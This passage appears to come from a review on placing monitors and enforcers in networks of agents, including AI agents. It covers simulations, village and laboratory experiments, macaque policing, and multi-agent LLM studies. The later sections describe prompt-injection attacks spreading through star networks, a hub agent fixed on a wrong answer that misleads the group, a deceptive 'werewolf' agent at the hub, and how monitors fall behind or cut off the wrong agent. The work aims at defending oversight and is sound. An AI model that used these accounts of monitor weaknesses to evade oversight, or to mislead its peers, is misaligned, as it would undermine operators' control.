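The snowdrift game gave a different result. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to clear it, but clearing it alone is better than staying stuck. Each driver therefore does best to cooperate by clearing the snow if the other defects, and to defect if the other cooperates. Guo and colleagues put autonomous agents in 4,871 positions, nearly half of the network. Agents that usually defected increased cooperation among the people when placed at the positions with the fewest links, but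 no longer helped when placed at those with the most links. This may be because people copied the successful hubs instead of cooperating in response to their defection.

The number of agents mattered in this game too. For a version without a network, where everyone could meet everyone, the researchers calculated how many agents it takes to make all the people behave alike. With one set of payoffs, all the people cooperate once agents that always defect make up about 29% of the population. If agents that always cooperate make up more than about 71%, all the people defect, because they can rely on the agents to do the work. An operator should therefore be careful with agents that help unconditionally. Agents whose help depends on the other agent's conduct don't create this chance to free-ride.

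### Cooperators that start at the hubs

Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, studied cooperators that can switch strategies. Each of 2,500 agents has a strategy and its own randomly drawn table of payoffs. Some tables describe a prisoner's dilemma, while others make cooperation the better choice. When an agent compares itself with a more successful neighbour, it may copy the neighbour's strategy, its payoff table or both. This resembles a market in which agents copy each other's contract terms as well as their conduct.

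The researchers placed a few cooperators on the biggest hubs of scale-free networks, and everyone else started as a defector. When agents considered copying payoff tables in only 10% of comparisons, three initial cooperators were enough to spread cooperation to about 2,000 agents, or 80% of the population. This worked whether the hubs had an extreme or a moderate number of connections.

When agents considered copying the tables in every comparison, cooperation was lower in more equal networks, where the hubs were smaller. The three starting cooperators averaged about 150 links each in the most unequal networks and about 20 in the most equal. An operator whose agents often renegotiate the terms they work under therefore has less reason to rely on moderately well-connected agents as examples.

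Sadekar and colleagues didn't test the same number of cooperators at random positions, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the hubs. Network structure alone had a large effect in their model. On a regular grid, where every agent has the same number of links, populations reached full cooperation from any starting share of cooperators when payoff tables rarely changed.

### Enforcers that work better together

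In *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2020) placed agents that reward and punish. A zero-determinant player chooses its moves in a repeated game so that its average payoff has a fixed linear relation to its opponents'. In one special case, it can set its opponents' average payoff whatever they do. Wang and colleagues use this to give cooperators the highest payoff the player can set and defectors the lowest. Several such players around the same agent form an alliance, which can set payoffs over a wider range.

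An ordinary agent in their model cooperates with probability e^d / (1 + e^d), where d is how much more it expects to earn by cooperating. Among ordinary agents, defecting has an advantage of 1 point. For the settings in their main simulation, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Zero-determinant neighbours | The agent also has ordinary neighbours | The agent has no other neighbours |
|---|---|---|
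| **0** | 27% | n/a |
| **1** | 50% | 73% |
| **2** | 95% | 98% |

A second enforcer adds more than the first when the two share a neighbor, whereas monitors that only observe have diminishing returns. Consider two enforcers in a ring. If they are far apart, each of their four neighbors' chance of cooperating rises from 27% to 50%, which adds about 0.9 cooperators on average. If only one agent sits between them, that agent's chance rises to 98% and the two outside neighbors' chances rise to 50%, which adds about 1.2.

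This can change the choice of positions, as it does in the twelve-agent network. A and H are the better pair for observing agents, but enforcers of this kind would produce slightly more cooperation at A and B, where an average of 5.8 of the ten other agents would cooperate, compared with 5.7 for A and H. Enforcers at A and B control C, D, E and F almost completely but don't affect H's group, while enforcers at A and H have a weaker influence on nearly every agent. An operator that has to prevent violations everywhere would still prefer A and H.

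Wang and colleagues searched five networks for the enforcer positions that maximise cooperation. Four had 80 agents each, and the fifth came from records of Bluetooth contacts between 54 devices that people carried.

| Network | Best positions found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Star** | The centre | One enforcer brings cooperation to 73%, and more add nothing |
| **Tree** | Agents with three links, the most in this tree | Cooperation rises slowly, but faster than in the ring with fewer than 30 enforcers |
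| **Ring** | Close enough together to share neighbours | Cooperation rises slowly, and overtakes the tree with more than 30 enforcers |
| **Mesh** | Mostly well-connected agents (51.7 links on average, compared with 39 for all agents) | With more than five enforcers, almost everyone cooperates |
| **Bluetooth contacts** | Agents with fewer links than average (16.8 compared with 21.8) but almost twice the average betweenness | Nearly as good as the mesh |

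The Bluetooth network is the clearest case against simply placing enforcers at hubs. Wang and colleagues suggest that it contained sparse groups that the hubs couldn't reach but agents between the groups could. They optimised the enforcers' positions but didn't compare them with random ones, so their results don't show how much worse random placement would have been.

The method also works only if the enforcers meet the same agents repeatedly, know the payoffs and control enough of each game to change them. Ordinary agents have to respond to those payoffs as the formula predicts. Enforcers that only send warnings wouldn't have the same power, wherever they were placed.

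### Will people and language models respond in the same way?

Experiments with people give mixed support for spreading cooperative agents widely. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that a few undercover bots that always cooperate can raise cooperation, especially if they deal with many different people instead of sharing the same partners. The advice for zero-determinant players is the opposite, but the always-cooperating bots had no sanctions to combine. In another experiment in the review, several well-dispersed undercover bots did not improve cooperation, even when they reciprocated.

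Changing which agents interact may work better than finding the best positions for enforcers. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% during the game. This worked better than adding tit-for-tat bots, which repeat a partner's last move, much like Fu and colleagues' reciprocating agents. An operator that controls which of its agents may interact can use the same approach.

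Language-model agents may not respond to network structure as people do. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024) compares language models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People tend to cooperate more on a fixed network, while the language models cooperated more when any agent could meet any other. The results also varied between models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, however, compares nine open-weight models with human data from a large experiment and finds one that reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation declined early and then levelled off. The match was uneven at finer levels of behaviour.

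The 4.8% threshold is therefore a starting point for tests and shouldn't be used in a deployment without them. The evidence for placing enforcers at hubs is also weaker if agents don't copy successful neighbours and users don't select agents for success.

### When to choose hubs

| Condition | Hubs compared with random positions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents copy successful neighbours, a few agents have most of the links, and only a few positions are available** | Better | Guo and colleagues' test with ten agents in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt |
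| **All links run to one centre** | Better for the first enforcer, with no gain from more | Wang and colleagues' star, where a random choice would find the centre only once in 80 tries |
| **Cooperators start at hubs and agents can copy each other's payoffs** | Probably better, but less reliable when payoffs change often and hubs are small | Sadekar and colleagues, without a random comparison |
| **All agents have the same number of links** | No difference, because there are no hubs, though spacing can matter | Wang and colleagues' ring |
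| **Agents neither copy their neighbours nor respond to the enforcer's rewards and sanctions** | Probably no difference | Follows from how the models work |
| **Sparse groups lie beyond the hubs' reach** | Possibly worse, so try agents with high betweenness | Wang and colleagues' Bluetooth network |
| **Agents at the hubs defect** | Worse in the prisoner's dilemma, and they lose their benefit in the snowdrift game | Guo and colleagues |
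| **Punishing costs the enforcer something for each case** | Possibly worse, because hubs may stop punishing | Mahmoud and colleagues' norms game |

An operator can test hub placement before committing to it by running copies of the system with the same number of enforcers at hubs and at random positions. Each arrangement needs several runs, since random placements can differ a lot. The operator should count violations by all ordinary agents, including those that no enforcer can reach, because a placement may reduce violations near the hubs while misconduct continues elsewhere. If hubs do better, the operator can add enforcers in small groups and stop when another group would prevent too little harm to justify adding it.

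## Evidence on central monitors from human and animal groups

Most of the evidence for placing enforcers at hubs comes from simulations, in which researchers decide how agents respond to rewards and sanctions. Experiments with people and animals can test whether a monitor's position matters without assuming those responses. But well-connected people also differ from others in wealth, personality and rank, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate.

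### Savings monitors in Indian villages

Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, tested whether people save more when another villager knows about their progress. In 60 villages in Karnataka, India, about 1,300 people set a six-month savings goal and got help opening an account. The researchers had a map of each village's social network that combined 12 kinds of relationship, such as visiting, lending money and giving advice.

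In 30 of the villages, random assignment determined which savers got a monitor and who the monitor was. Every two weeks, a surveyor checked each saver's balance and reminded the saver of the goal, then visited the monitor to pass the information on. Savers without a monitor got the same visits and reminders. Because monitors got their information from the surveyors, a monitor's position could affect who heard the news next, but not what the monitor learned.

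| Comparison | Difference in total savings |
|---|---|
| **Any monitor instead of none** | 36% higher |
| **Monitor one standard deviation more central** | 16.8% higher |
| **Monitor two links from the saver instead of three** | 20.3% higher |

Total savings include cash at home and other accounts, so savers weren't just moving money to where the monitor could see it. Centrality here means eigenvector centrality. These figures come from the researchers' preferred analysis. The article's introduction gives 14% for a one-standard-deviation increase in centrality and 16% for the same increase in closeness. The estimates are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the effect of having any monitor runs from about 5% to 76%.

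Monitors couldn't fine anyone, but they earned a small bonus if their saver reached half the goal and a larger one for the full goal. If monitors had pushed savers to secure the bonus, many savers would likely have stopped just above the halfway mark. They didn't, so the bonuses probably don't explain the result.

### Why both centrality and closeness matter

Breza and Chandrasekhar explain the results with a model of reputation. Some people are responsible and others are not, and saving takes less effort for the responsible ones. Other villagers can't observe this trait directly, so they infer it from what they hear about a person's savings. A person saves if:

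q × [y(1) − y(0)] > c

Here c is the effort of saving, and y(1) − y(0) is how much more the saver gains from meeting an informed villager after saving than after failing to save. The number of informed villagers that the saver expects to meet is q. In a village of n people:

q = n × (closeness of saver and monitor) + (1/n) × (monitor's centrality) × (saver's centrality)

Suppose a good reputation is worth 4 points per informed villager, and the burden of saving is 10 points for a responsible person and 30 for an irresponsible one. With two informed villagers (q = 2), the benefit is 8, so neither person saves. With three (q = 3), the benefit is 12, so the responsible person saves. A better-placed monitor therefore changes the behaviour of people who were already close to saving.

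A central monitor raises q because more people hear the news, while a close monitor raises it because the people who hear are the ones the saver is likely to meet. In the twelve-agent network, suppose C breaks a norm and the operator tells one monitor, which passes the news only to its neighbours. A monitor at H would tell four agents, none of which deals with C. A monitor at D would tell only A and B, but they are the only agents C deals with.

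Several findings support this explanation. Sixty-three percent of monitors told others about their saver's progress, and 40% of monitored savers knew that their monitor had done so. Fifteen months after the experiment, the researchers asked other villagers how good particular savers were at meeting their goals. The answers were more likely to match a saver's actual result if the saver's monitor had been central. Breza and Chandrasekhar don't claim that these changes in opinion account for the extra savings.

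The researchers also tried separate maps of financial ties and of advice. Neither predicted savings once they included the full map, although these estimates were noisy. News about a saver can pass from a colleague to a friend to a neighbour, so a map of one kind of relationship misses much of its route. This is another reason to map all of an AI system's channels together.

In the other 30 villages, savers chose their own monitors. They saved about as much as people with randomly assigned monitors, but so did savers without monitors in the same 30 villages. The researchers suspect that choosing monitors got whole villages talking about savings. An extension of their model predicts that responsible savers will want central monitors, while irresponsible ones will want monitors whom few people listen to. That prediction is a good reason not to let AI agents choose their own monitors.

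### Observers and punishers in a trust game

The savings monitors had information but no power to punish. *Network Centrality and Informal Institutions* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy, 2015) compared information with the power to punish, using games among people who knew each other in 40 villages in the same state.

A sender and a receiver each start with 60 rupees. The sender gives the receiver any part of his or her 60 rupees, the researchers triple that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender gives all 60, the pair has 240 rupees to divide instead of 120. But a receiver who cares only about the money in the game will return nothing, so the sender risks losing the whole gift. Senders gave 28.4 rupees on average.

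Participants played three versions:

- **No third party:** only the sender and receiver take part.
- **Observer:** a third villager watches but can't do anything during the game.
- **Punisher:** the third villager watches and can also pay to fine the receiver, who loses 4 rupees for every rupee the punisher spends.

An observer can influence the receiver only through what happens afterwards, such as the observer telling others or refusing a favour. If senders give more in front of a central observer than in front of a peripheral one, the difference measures what centrality adds through information. A punisher has the same influence and can also impose a fine, so subtracting the observer's centrality effect from the punisher's leaves what centrality adds through enforcement.

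| Third party at the 75th percentile of centrality instead of the 25th | Increase in the sender's transfer | Share of the average transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Through information** | 2.6 rupees | 9% |
| **Through enforcement** | 3.4 rupees | 12% |
| **Both** | 6.0 rupees | 21% |

About two fifths of the effect therefore comes from information and three fifths from enforcement. The researchers call this a 21% gain in efficiency, but 21% is the increase in the amount transferred. The pair's total rises by 7% before any fines, because each rupee sent adds two to the total, so 6 more rupees add 12 to an average of about 177.

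The enforcement result is also more reliable than the information result. When the researchers left out their adjustments for caste, wealth, education and similar traits, the enforcement result hardly changed, but they could no longer distinguish the information effect from zero.

Adding a third party made no measurable difference on average, because some positions helped and others hurt. When the third parties were the least central villagers, letting them impose fines lowered transfers by 4.9 rupees compared with letting them only observe. Position mattered most when the sender and receiver were more than two links apart. A peripheral punisher then lowered transfers by 11.9% of the average compared with having no third party, while a central one raised them by 9.1%. Pairs with closer ties did better without a punisher. The researchers suggest that the threat of a fine can make people less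 willing to cooperate unprompted, and that a peripheral punisher is too weak to make up for the loss.

Breza and colleagues think the most plausible reason the same fine works better in the hands of a central person is that central people have less to fear from retaliation. A central villager can damage the reputation of anyone who retaliates, or withhold favours from them, and so can punish more freely. The experiment didn't test this directly. It did show that village leaders and members of higher castes had no similar advantage, so formal rank doesn't seem to explain the effect. The researchers chose punishers at random but didn't randomise who was central, so the effect may also reflect other traits of central villagers that they didn't measure, such as being more persuasive or better liked.

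### Who can watch and punish whom in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by placing strangers in artificial networks. Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*, had 264 students play a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student had 25 tokens, and every token contributed paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 40 tokens. Students then saw the contributions of the people they monitored and could punish them, paying half a token for each token they took away. Students kept the same network position for 15 rounds but met new partners in each round.

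When all four students could monitor each other, a total of 12 one-way links, they contributed 56% of their tokens. In a one-way circle, where each student monitored the next, there were only four links. Contributions in the circle averaged 60%, which was not significantly different from 56% but was higher than in the six other networks. In one of those six, three students monitored each other but nobody monitored the fourth, so it had six links, two more than the circle.

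Overall, contributions were higher in the four networks where everyone had a monitor than in the four where at least one person had none. So giving every agent at least one monitor may do more for deterrence than adding monitors to agents that already have one. The circle's high ranking is less certain, because in an earlier experiment by Carpenter, people contributed less in a one-way circle than when everyone monitored everyone.

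Two of the networks had a single student in the centre. In the "prison guard" network, the central student monitored the other three and nobody monitored the guard. This was one of the four networks with lower contributions. In the two-way star, which was one of the four with higher contributions, the other three could also monitor and punish the central student. The guard also had tokens to contribute, and could keep them without being punished. A dedicated monitor has no contribution to withhold, but a working agent at the centre does, so it needs others to check it.

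In these networks, students who couldn't punish someone also couldn't see that person's contribution. *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games* (Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2014) separated seeing from punishing. Its 84 groups of four kept the same members for 20 rounds. Everyone saw all contributions and punishments, and only who could punish whom varied.

Contributions stayed high when all four group members could punish each other, and also when three could punish each other and the fourth could neither punish nor be punished. They declined when the group was split into two pairs and people could punish only their partner. They still declined when the researchers let partners impose larger fines, so that each person could lose as much as in the group where everyone could punish everyone. Heavier penalties may therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation if an operator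 splits enforcement among isolated pairs of agents.

The exempt fourth member did less harm here than the unmonitored student in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the others could see what the exempt member contributed, or because the groups stayed together long enough for reputations to form. The power to punish also did harm, since some people used it for revenge, and even high contributors got punished.

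### Removing three males from a group of macaques

In the experiments with people, researchers assigned monitors to positions. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) instead removed established monitors from a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in the United States. Three high-ranking males did most of the group's policing, which meant stepping into fights without taking sides. They intervened in only a small share of the fights.

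On randomly chosen days about two weeks apart, the researchers moved the three males indoors for ten hours. The others could still see and hear them, and the short absence gave them little opportunity to compete for the vacant ranks. The researchers recorded who groomed, played with, sat against or sat near whom, and compared three networks:

1. the whole group on normal days
2. the same normal days, with the three males deleted from the data
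3. the days when the males were actually away

Comparing the first two networks shows how many links disappear only because they belonged to the males. Any further change in the third network must come from the behaviour of the remaining monkeys. The table gives the average number of partners per monkey.

| Activity | Normal days | Males deleted from the data | Males away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grooming** | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
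| **Play** | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| **Sitting in contact** | 16.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| **Sitting within reach** | 26.5 | 24.2 | 25.0 |

About half of the fall in grooming partners, and nearly all of the fall in play partners, came from changes among the monkeys that stayed. The other two activities showed no significant change among them. While the males were away, monkeys also tended to groom, play and sit with others that had a similar number of partners. No other monkey took over the policing. An earlier analysis by the same researchers found more aggression and less reconciliation on days when the males were away.

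The males' positions differed from one network to another. Macaques bare their teeth to signal submission, acknowledging another's power, and these males received far more of these signals than other monkeys did. In the grooming and sitting networks they were well connected but not exceptional, and they didn't link otherwise separate groups, so ranking monkeys by betweenness on those networks would not have singled them out. Similarly, an operator who looks only at message traffic could miss the most important enforcer when that agent's influence comes from its power to approve or block other agents' actions.

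Flack and colleagues checked whether losing any monkey would have similar effects. A low-ranking female left the group permanently because of illness, and her departure didn't reduce grooming or play. However, monkeys became more likely to sit near the neighbours of their neighbours both after she left and when the males were away, so that change can't be attributed to the loss of policing. She was also a weak control because she was only one female and left once, in cooler weather, while the three males left repeatedly.

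The experiment covers one captive group, and researchers always removed the three males together. It can't show whether one remaining policer would have been enough, or whether some of the change came from losing the males' other roles. Operators can still use the same comparison, between actually removing a monitor and deleting it from the data, to test what their own systems lose without it.

### What carries over to AI agents

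The effect of reputation depends on conditions that many AI systems lack. Villagers deal for years with neighbours who remember their past conduct. A language-model agent may start each task with no record of earlier ones, and its partners may not know that they have dealt with it before. Breza and Chandrasekhar expect their mechanism to be weak even among people in cities, who can often turn to others outside their network. The same concern applies to an AI agent that can easily find new partners. For reputation to restrain such an agent, the operator has to provide a lasting record of its conduct and consequences that depend on that record. Keeping the record requires the same stable identities as reliability scores.

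Gossip in a village spreads one conversation at a time, so it matters who starts it, but software can send a verified report to every agent at once from any position in the network. The part of the centrality effect that comes from spreading information may therefore shrink or disappear in a system with a shared register of violations. This part should matter more where agents learn about each other only through neighbours, as in the ostracism model of Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues.

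Enforcement accounted for most of the effect in the trust game, but it is the part least likely to transfer to AI agents if fear of retaliation explains it. A central villager has friends, favours to give and an established standing, and the policing macaques had the acknowledged submission of the group. A software enforcer gains none of this from being attached to a hub. Its power comes from its permissions, which the operator can also give to an enforcer at the edge of the network. Position then affects what the enforcer can see and block, but no longer whether it acts. An exception is a system in which working agents punish one another and can retaliate, for instance by making false reports or withholding work.

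The laboratory results depend less on status, because the participants were strangers. They support monitoring every agent, as do Sobkowicz's simulations, in which violators survived among agents with too few vigilant neighbours. But groups of four students provide limited evidence for designing a network of hundreds of agents, and language models don't always respond to network structure as people do.

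The design of the trust game may be more useful to an operator than its 21% figure. An operator testing hub placement on copies of its system can try each position with a monitor that only reports and with one that can also impose sanctions. It can then compare both with runs that have no monitor. If central positions do better only when the monitor can impose sanctions, sending its reports to more agents won't replace a good position. The runs without a monitor are needed because a badly placed punisher in the villages was worse than none.

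## When a central agent becomes a single point of failure

An agent is a chokepoint if so much traffic or oversight depends on it that its failure disables a large part of the system. A hub that also holds a monitor can easily become a chokepoint. In the macaque group, no other animal took over the policing while the three males were away.

A monitor at a hub can break down, fall behind or make a mistake. If the hub is also the most capable agent, it can end up both doing the work and judging it. Anyone who wants to influence the whole network also has a reason to start with its hubs. A spare monitor protects against a breakdown, but not against a hub that misleads every agent that reads its messages.

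### When the monitor at the hub falls behind or is wrong

A monitor at a hub has the most messages to check. Suppose every link in the twelve-agent network carries ten messages a minute and each monitor can check 50 a minute. The monitor at A receives 60, so its backlog grows by ten messages a minute, and after an hour a new message waits 12 minutes to be checked. If the monitor instead skips what it can't check in time, it misses one message in six. Monitors at H and L, which receive 40 and 10 messages a minute, can keep up. An operator that only checks whether its monitors are running wouldn't notice the problem at A, so it should also track the age of the oldest unchecked message.

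A monitor that makes mistakes can do more damage than one that is slow, especially if it can cut agents off. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the reply with those of the agent's neighbours and of the whole group. The detector learns from attack-free conversations with artificial distortions added, so it needs no examples of real attacks. Every main test had exactly three compromised agents, so the detector flagged the three agents whose replies fitted in least and cut their links.

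The star layout was the most vulnerable in one test, where attackers planted instructions in the prompts of agents answering commonsense questions. Without a defence, the attack success rate after three rounds was 50% in the star, 42% in a chain and 33% in a tree. The BlindGuard defence reduced the star's rate to 22%.

One question was where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. In the star network, BlindGuard flagged the harmless central agent and cut its outgoing links. A compromised agent at the edge had already sent its wrong answer to the central agent, which could no longer pass it on. The edge agents had no links to each other, so the attack spread no further.

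Miao and colleagues present this as a case of containment working despite the error. But the cut also stopped every correct message, because the outer agents in a star can communicate only through the centre. Losing contact probably mattered little in this test, since each agent could answer a multiple-choice question alone. In runs without attacks, the star's accuracy was also the same with and without BlindGuard, at 90% on one set of questions and 100% on another. A team that relies on an orchestrator to assign work and combine results could not continue without it.

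The cost of a false alarm therefore depends on where the accused agent sits. The table shows how many of the 66 pairs in the twelve-agent network lose contact if a monitor wrongly cuts off one agent:

| Agent cut off | Number of links | Pairs that lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 41 |
| **B** | 5 | 11 |
| **G** | 2 | 41 |
| **H** | 4 | 44 |

A and B have almost the same degree, but a false alarm about A does nearly four times as much damage. An operator should require stronger evidence to cut off A, G or H than to cut off B.

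Central agents may also attract more false alarms. Miao and colleagues examined their detector's errors and found that it could flag harmless agents for unusual reasoning, such as adding an assumption no other agent had made. It could also miss compromised agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible objections. A harmless orchestrator may look like an outlier because it writes plans and summaries while its workers write answers. The tests did not examine this, but an operator can reduce the risk by comparing an orchestrator's messages with its own earlier ones.

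### The most capable agent in the central position

Operators have a good reason to put their best model at the centre. Liu and colleagues tested this placement with the graph-colouring task from *AgentsNet*, in which each agent must choose a colour that none of its neighbours has chosen. A perfect solution always exists, and every link between two agents of the same colour counts as a conflict. Two agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, and the rest ran on a 1.5-billion-parameter version. The researchers put these two agents at either the positions with the most links or those with the fewest.

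| Network | Agents | Conflicts avoided by putting the strong agents at the hubs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few large hubs** | 8 | 1.5 |
| **A few large hubs** | 16 | 5.8 |
| **A few large hubs** | 50 | 10.6 |
| **Small-world, with weak hubs** | 16 | 2.2 |
| **Small-world, with weak hubs** | 32 | −2.9 |

Much of the growth from 1.5 to 10.6 comes from the size of the networks. Networks built this way have about 12 links with 8 agents and 96 with 50, so the strong agents' position prevented conflicts on about an eighth of the links in the smallest networks and a ninth in the largest. Still, two strong agents achieved nearly the same result per link when they made up only 4% of a group of 50 as when they made up a quarter of a group of 8.

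The advantage shrank in small-world networks, where the best-connected agents have only slightly more links than the rest. It reversed with 32 agents, but Liu and colleagues call the reversal suggestive and did not record the results of individual runs in this test. The advantage was also unreliable in teams of coding agents whose tasks were scored separately, where strong agents did better at the hub in one set of runs and worse in another.

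These results concern agents that do the work, and the central agents in the colouring task did not judge anyone. An orchestrator often does work and also reviews it. Suppose an orchestrator, A, writes part of a program and reviews all of it. The program contains 100 errors, 40 of them in A's own code. A catches 90% of the other agents' errors but only 20% of its own, because it still has the misunderstandings that caused them. That leaves 6 errors from the others and 32 from A. If a weaker agent reviews A's code instead and catches 60% of its errors, the total falls from 38 to 22. The second reviewer can be less capable than A as long as it doesn't share A's misunderstandings.

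### Why hubs are attractive targets for influence

An agent that many others read is a valuable target for persuasion. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates 80 agents on a scale-free network and a planner that sends them persuasive messages to try to make them cooperate. Every ten steps, the system chooses one of six possible campaigns and sends it to about 12% of the agents. To test the safeguards, the researchers designed most of the alternatives to break the rules, for example by using fear or misleading claims.

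The agents are equations and don't read any text. An agent's probability of cooperating is:

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −0.25 + 2.1p + 0.85es

Here p is the agent's own inclination to cooperate, e is its accumulated exposure to the campaigns, and s is how susceptible it is. An agent with average starting values (p = 0.42 and s = 0.55) cooperates 65% of the time without exposure and 77% of the time with an exposure of 1.2. Exposure also spreads along the links and fades over time.

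The researchers compared three ways of selecting a campaign. The unconstrained planner chose the campaign predicted to produce the most cooperation. A simple filter banned campaigns that were very intense or that used fear or exaggerated or misleading claims, then chose the most intense one remaining. Full governance used the same bans but also favoured gentler campaigns, reduced each dose by 30% and made exposure fade faster.

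| | Unconstrained | Simple filter | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| **Autonomy** | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| **Average exposure** | 1.235 | 0.370 | 0.135 |
| **Extra exposure of hubs, averaged over the run** | 0.493 | 0.165 | 0.082 |

In all ten rounds, the unconstrained planner chose a fear-themed campaign aimed at hubs. It achieved the most cooperation but the least autonomy of the three methods. The table shows one run. Over five runs, the planner averaged 0.860 for cooperation and 0.892 for autonomy, and the methods ranked in the same order.

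The language model that proposed campaigns consistently suggested moral appeals with factual claims, and the fear-themed messages came from alternatives that the researchers had planted. The result therefore shows what a selector picks when cooperation is its only criterion, not that a language model invents such campaigns by itself. The loss of autonomy was also calculated rather than observed. The simulation sets autonomy at 1 minus 0.18 times the average of exposure multiplied by susceptibility, so more exposure lowers the score by definition.

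The simple filter alone recovered about four fifths of the autonomy that full governance did. A monitor at a hub can apply this kind of filter to incoming messages and limit how many the hub receives from one source. If the monitor is a language model, it reads the same persuasive text as the hub, so fixed limits on volume are a useful second safeguard.

### How a hub can reduce a large group to a few opinions

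Once a hub has accepted a false claim, the damage depends on how much attention the other agents give the hub. The exposure map doesn't show this, so Liu and colleagues also calculate realised influence, which is how much each source contributes to what an agent ends up believing. A source's realised influence can differ greatly between two agents with identical inboxes if one takes in every message and the other takes in only the most prominent.

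Their model first gives each source j a score for each reader i:

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ πⱼ

As before, wᵢⱼ is the source's share of the reader's incoming messages, and πⱼ is the source's Katz–Bonacich centrality. The reader's attention is then divided as follows:

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β)

The attention width β determines how strongly the reader favours its highest-scoring sources. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

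| Attention width β | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1 (narrow)** | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| **1** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **10 (wide)** | 36% | 34% | 30% |

In the experiments, β was a setting in the software that assembled each agent's prompt, and was not included in the prompt itself. The software added messages, starting with the highest weight, until they accounted for 90% of the reader's attention, and left out the rest. In this example, the reader would receive one source when β is 0.1, two when it is 1, and all three when it is 10. An operator makes a similar choice when limiting how many messages go into an agent's prompt.

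To measure the effect on the group, let qᵢ be the weight of agent i's initial opinion in the group's final estimate. The effective number of opinions is:

N = 1 / Σᵢ qᵢ²

If 100 agents have equal weight, N is 100. If two of them have half the weight each, N is 2, and the group's estimate is no more reliable than the average of two opinions. Liu and colleagues prove that N stays at 8 or below, however many agents there are, under these conditions:

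- The links are fixed, and influence can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries.
- One hub is the highest-scoring source for every other agent, and the hub has a single highest-scoring source of its own.
- The agents' initial opinions have independent errors of the same typical size.
- Agents keep averaging what they read for a long time and give almost no extra weight to their own first opinion.
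- Attention is narrow enough.

The last condition has an exact form. If no agent has more than d sources, and every agent's top source scores at least r times as high as its next one, then:

N ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ)², where ρ = (d − 1) × r^(−1/β)

The limit is 8 when ρ is one half, which happens at a β of about 0.19 if each agent has 20 sources and the top source scores twice as high as the next. When β is 0.1, the limit falls to about 2.1. It approaches 2 because every other agent follows the hub, the hub follows one other agent, and those two end up with nearly all the weight.

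Wide attention removes most of this concentration, but well-connected agents still count for more. If links run both ways, N approaches the square of the sum of all degrees, divided by the sum of the squared degrees. For the twelve-agent network, this is 30²/104, or about 8.7. N reaches the number of agents only if they all have the same degree.

The paper also tests real language models on problems in which each agent holds a different clue. The hub was fixed on a wrong answer and could not read the other agents' messages. With eight agents, the group answered 8% of the problems correctly when attention was narrow and 73% when it was wide. Without the fixed wrong answer, the group got 58% right even with narrow attention. Adding agents did not reduce the hub's influence, as groups of 24 got only 5% right with narrow attention. The hub ran on the same model as the others, so it misled them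 because of its position and its fixed answer, not because it was less capable.

Widening attention helped much less in a debate task where agents started with the whole question, raising accuracy by only 7 percentage points. It can also overload a weak model. With Llama-3.1-8B and no misleading hub, accuracy in the clue task fell from 55% to 33% as agents saw more messages. So an operator can't solve the problem just by showing every message to every agent.

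### A pricing rule that limits each source's influence

Liu and colleagues propose limiting how much attention any source can receive in total. Each source j has a price yⱼ, which starts at 1, and the software divides the source's weight by this price:

Cᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / yⱼ) / Σₖ (sᵢₖ^(1/β) / yₖ)

After each round, the software adds up the attention that each source received from all readers, aⱼ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ, and multiplies the source's price by this total. The price rises if the source received more than one reader's worth of attention and falls if it received less.

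In an example network of ten agents, one is a hub. Each of the other nine gives the hub 80% of its attention and divides the rest equally among the other eight. The hub divides its attention equally among all nine. The hub therefore receives 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 readers' worth of attention, while each of the others receives 0.31. After one price update, the hub's share of each reader's attention falls from 80% to 15%. After a second, it falls to 11%, about the same as every other agent's.

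In the clue task with eight agents, the rule that equalises attention raised accuracy from 8% to 67% when attention was narrow. When attention was wide, accuracy was 60% with the rule and 73% without it, although results varied a good deal between runs. The rule also worked less well in a game where villagers must identify a "werewolf" that sits at the hub and makes false accusations. With narrow attention, the villagers never found the werewolf without the rule. With the rule and prices fully adjusted in every round, they found it in 55% of games with 6 agents and 24% of games with 16. With only one price update per round, they found it in 18% of games with 16 agents.

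In a star network, pricing can't help an agent that has only one source, because that source's price cancels out of the formula and the source keeps all of the agent's attention. The operator has to add other links first.

Equalising attention also reduces the influence of a hub that is right. If the operator knows how accurate each agent is, a variant of the rule can give better-informed agents a larger share of attention. Correctors worked best at hubs in Itkin's tests, and an operator that uses pricing should probably exempt verified corrections to avoid losing much of that benefit. Strong workers may not need an exemption. In the colouring task with 16 agents, equalising attention reduced conflicts, and having strong agents at the hubs still helped.

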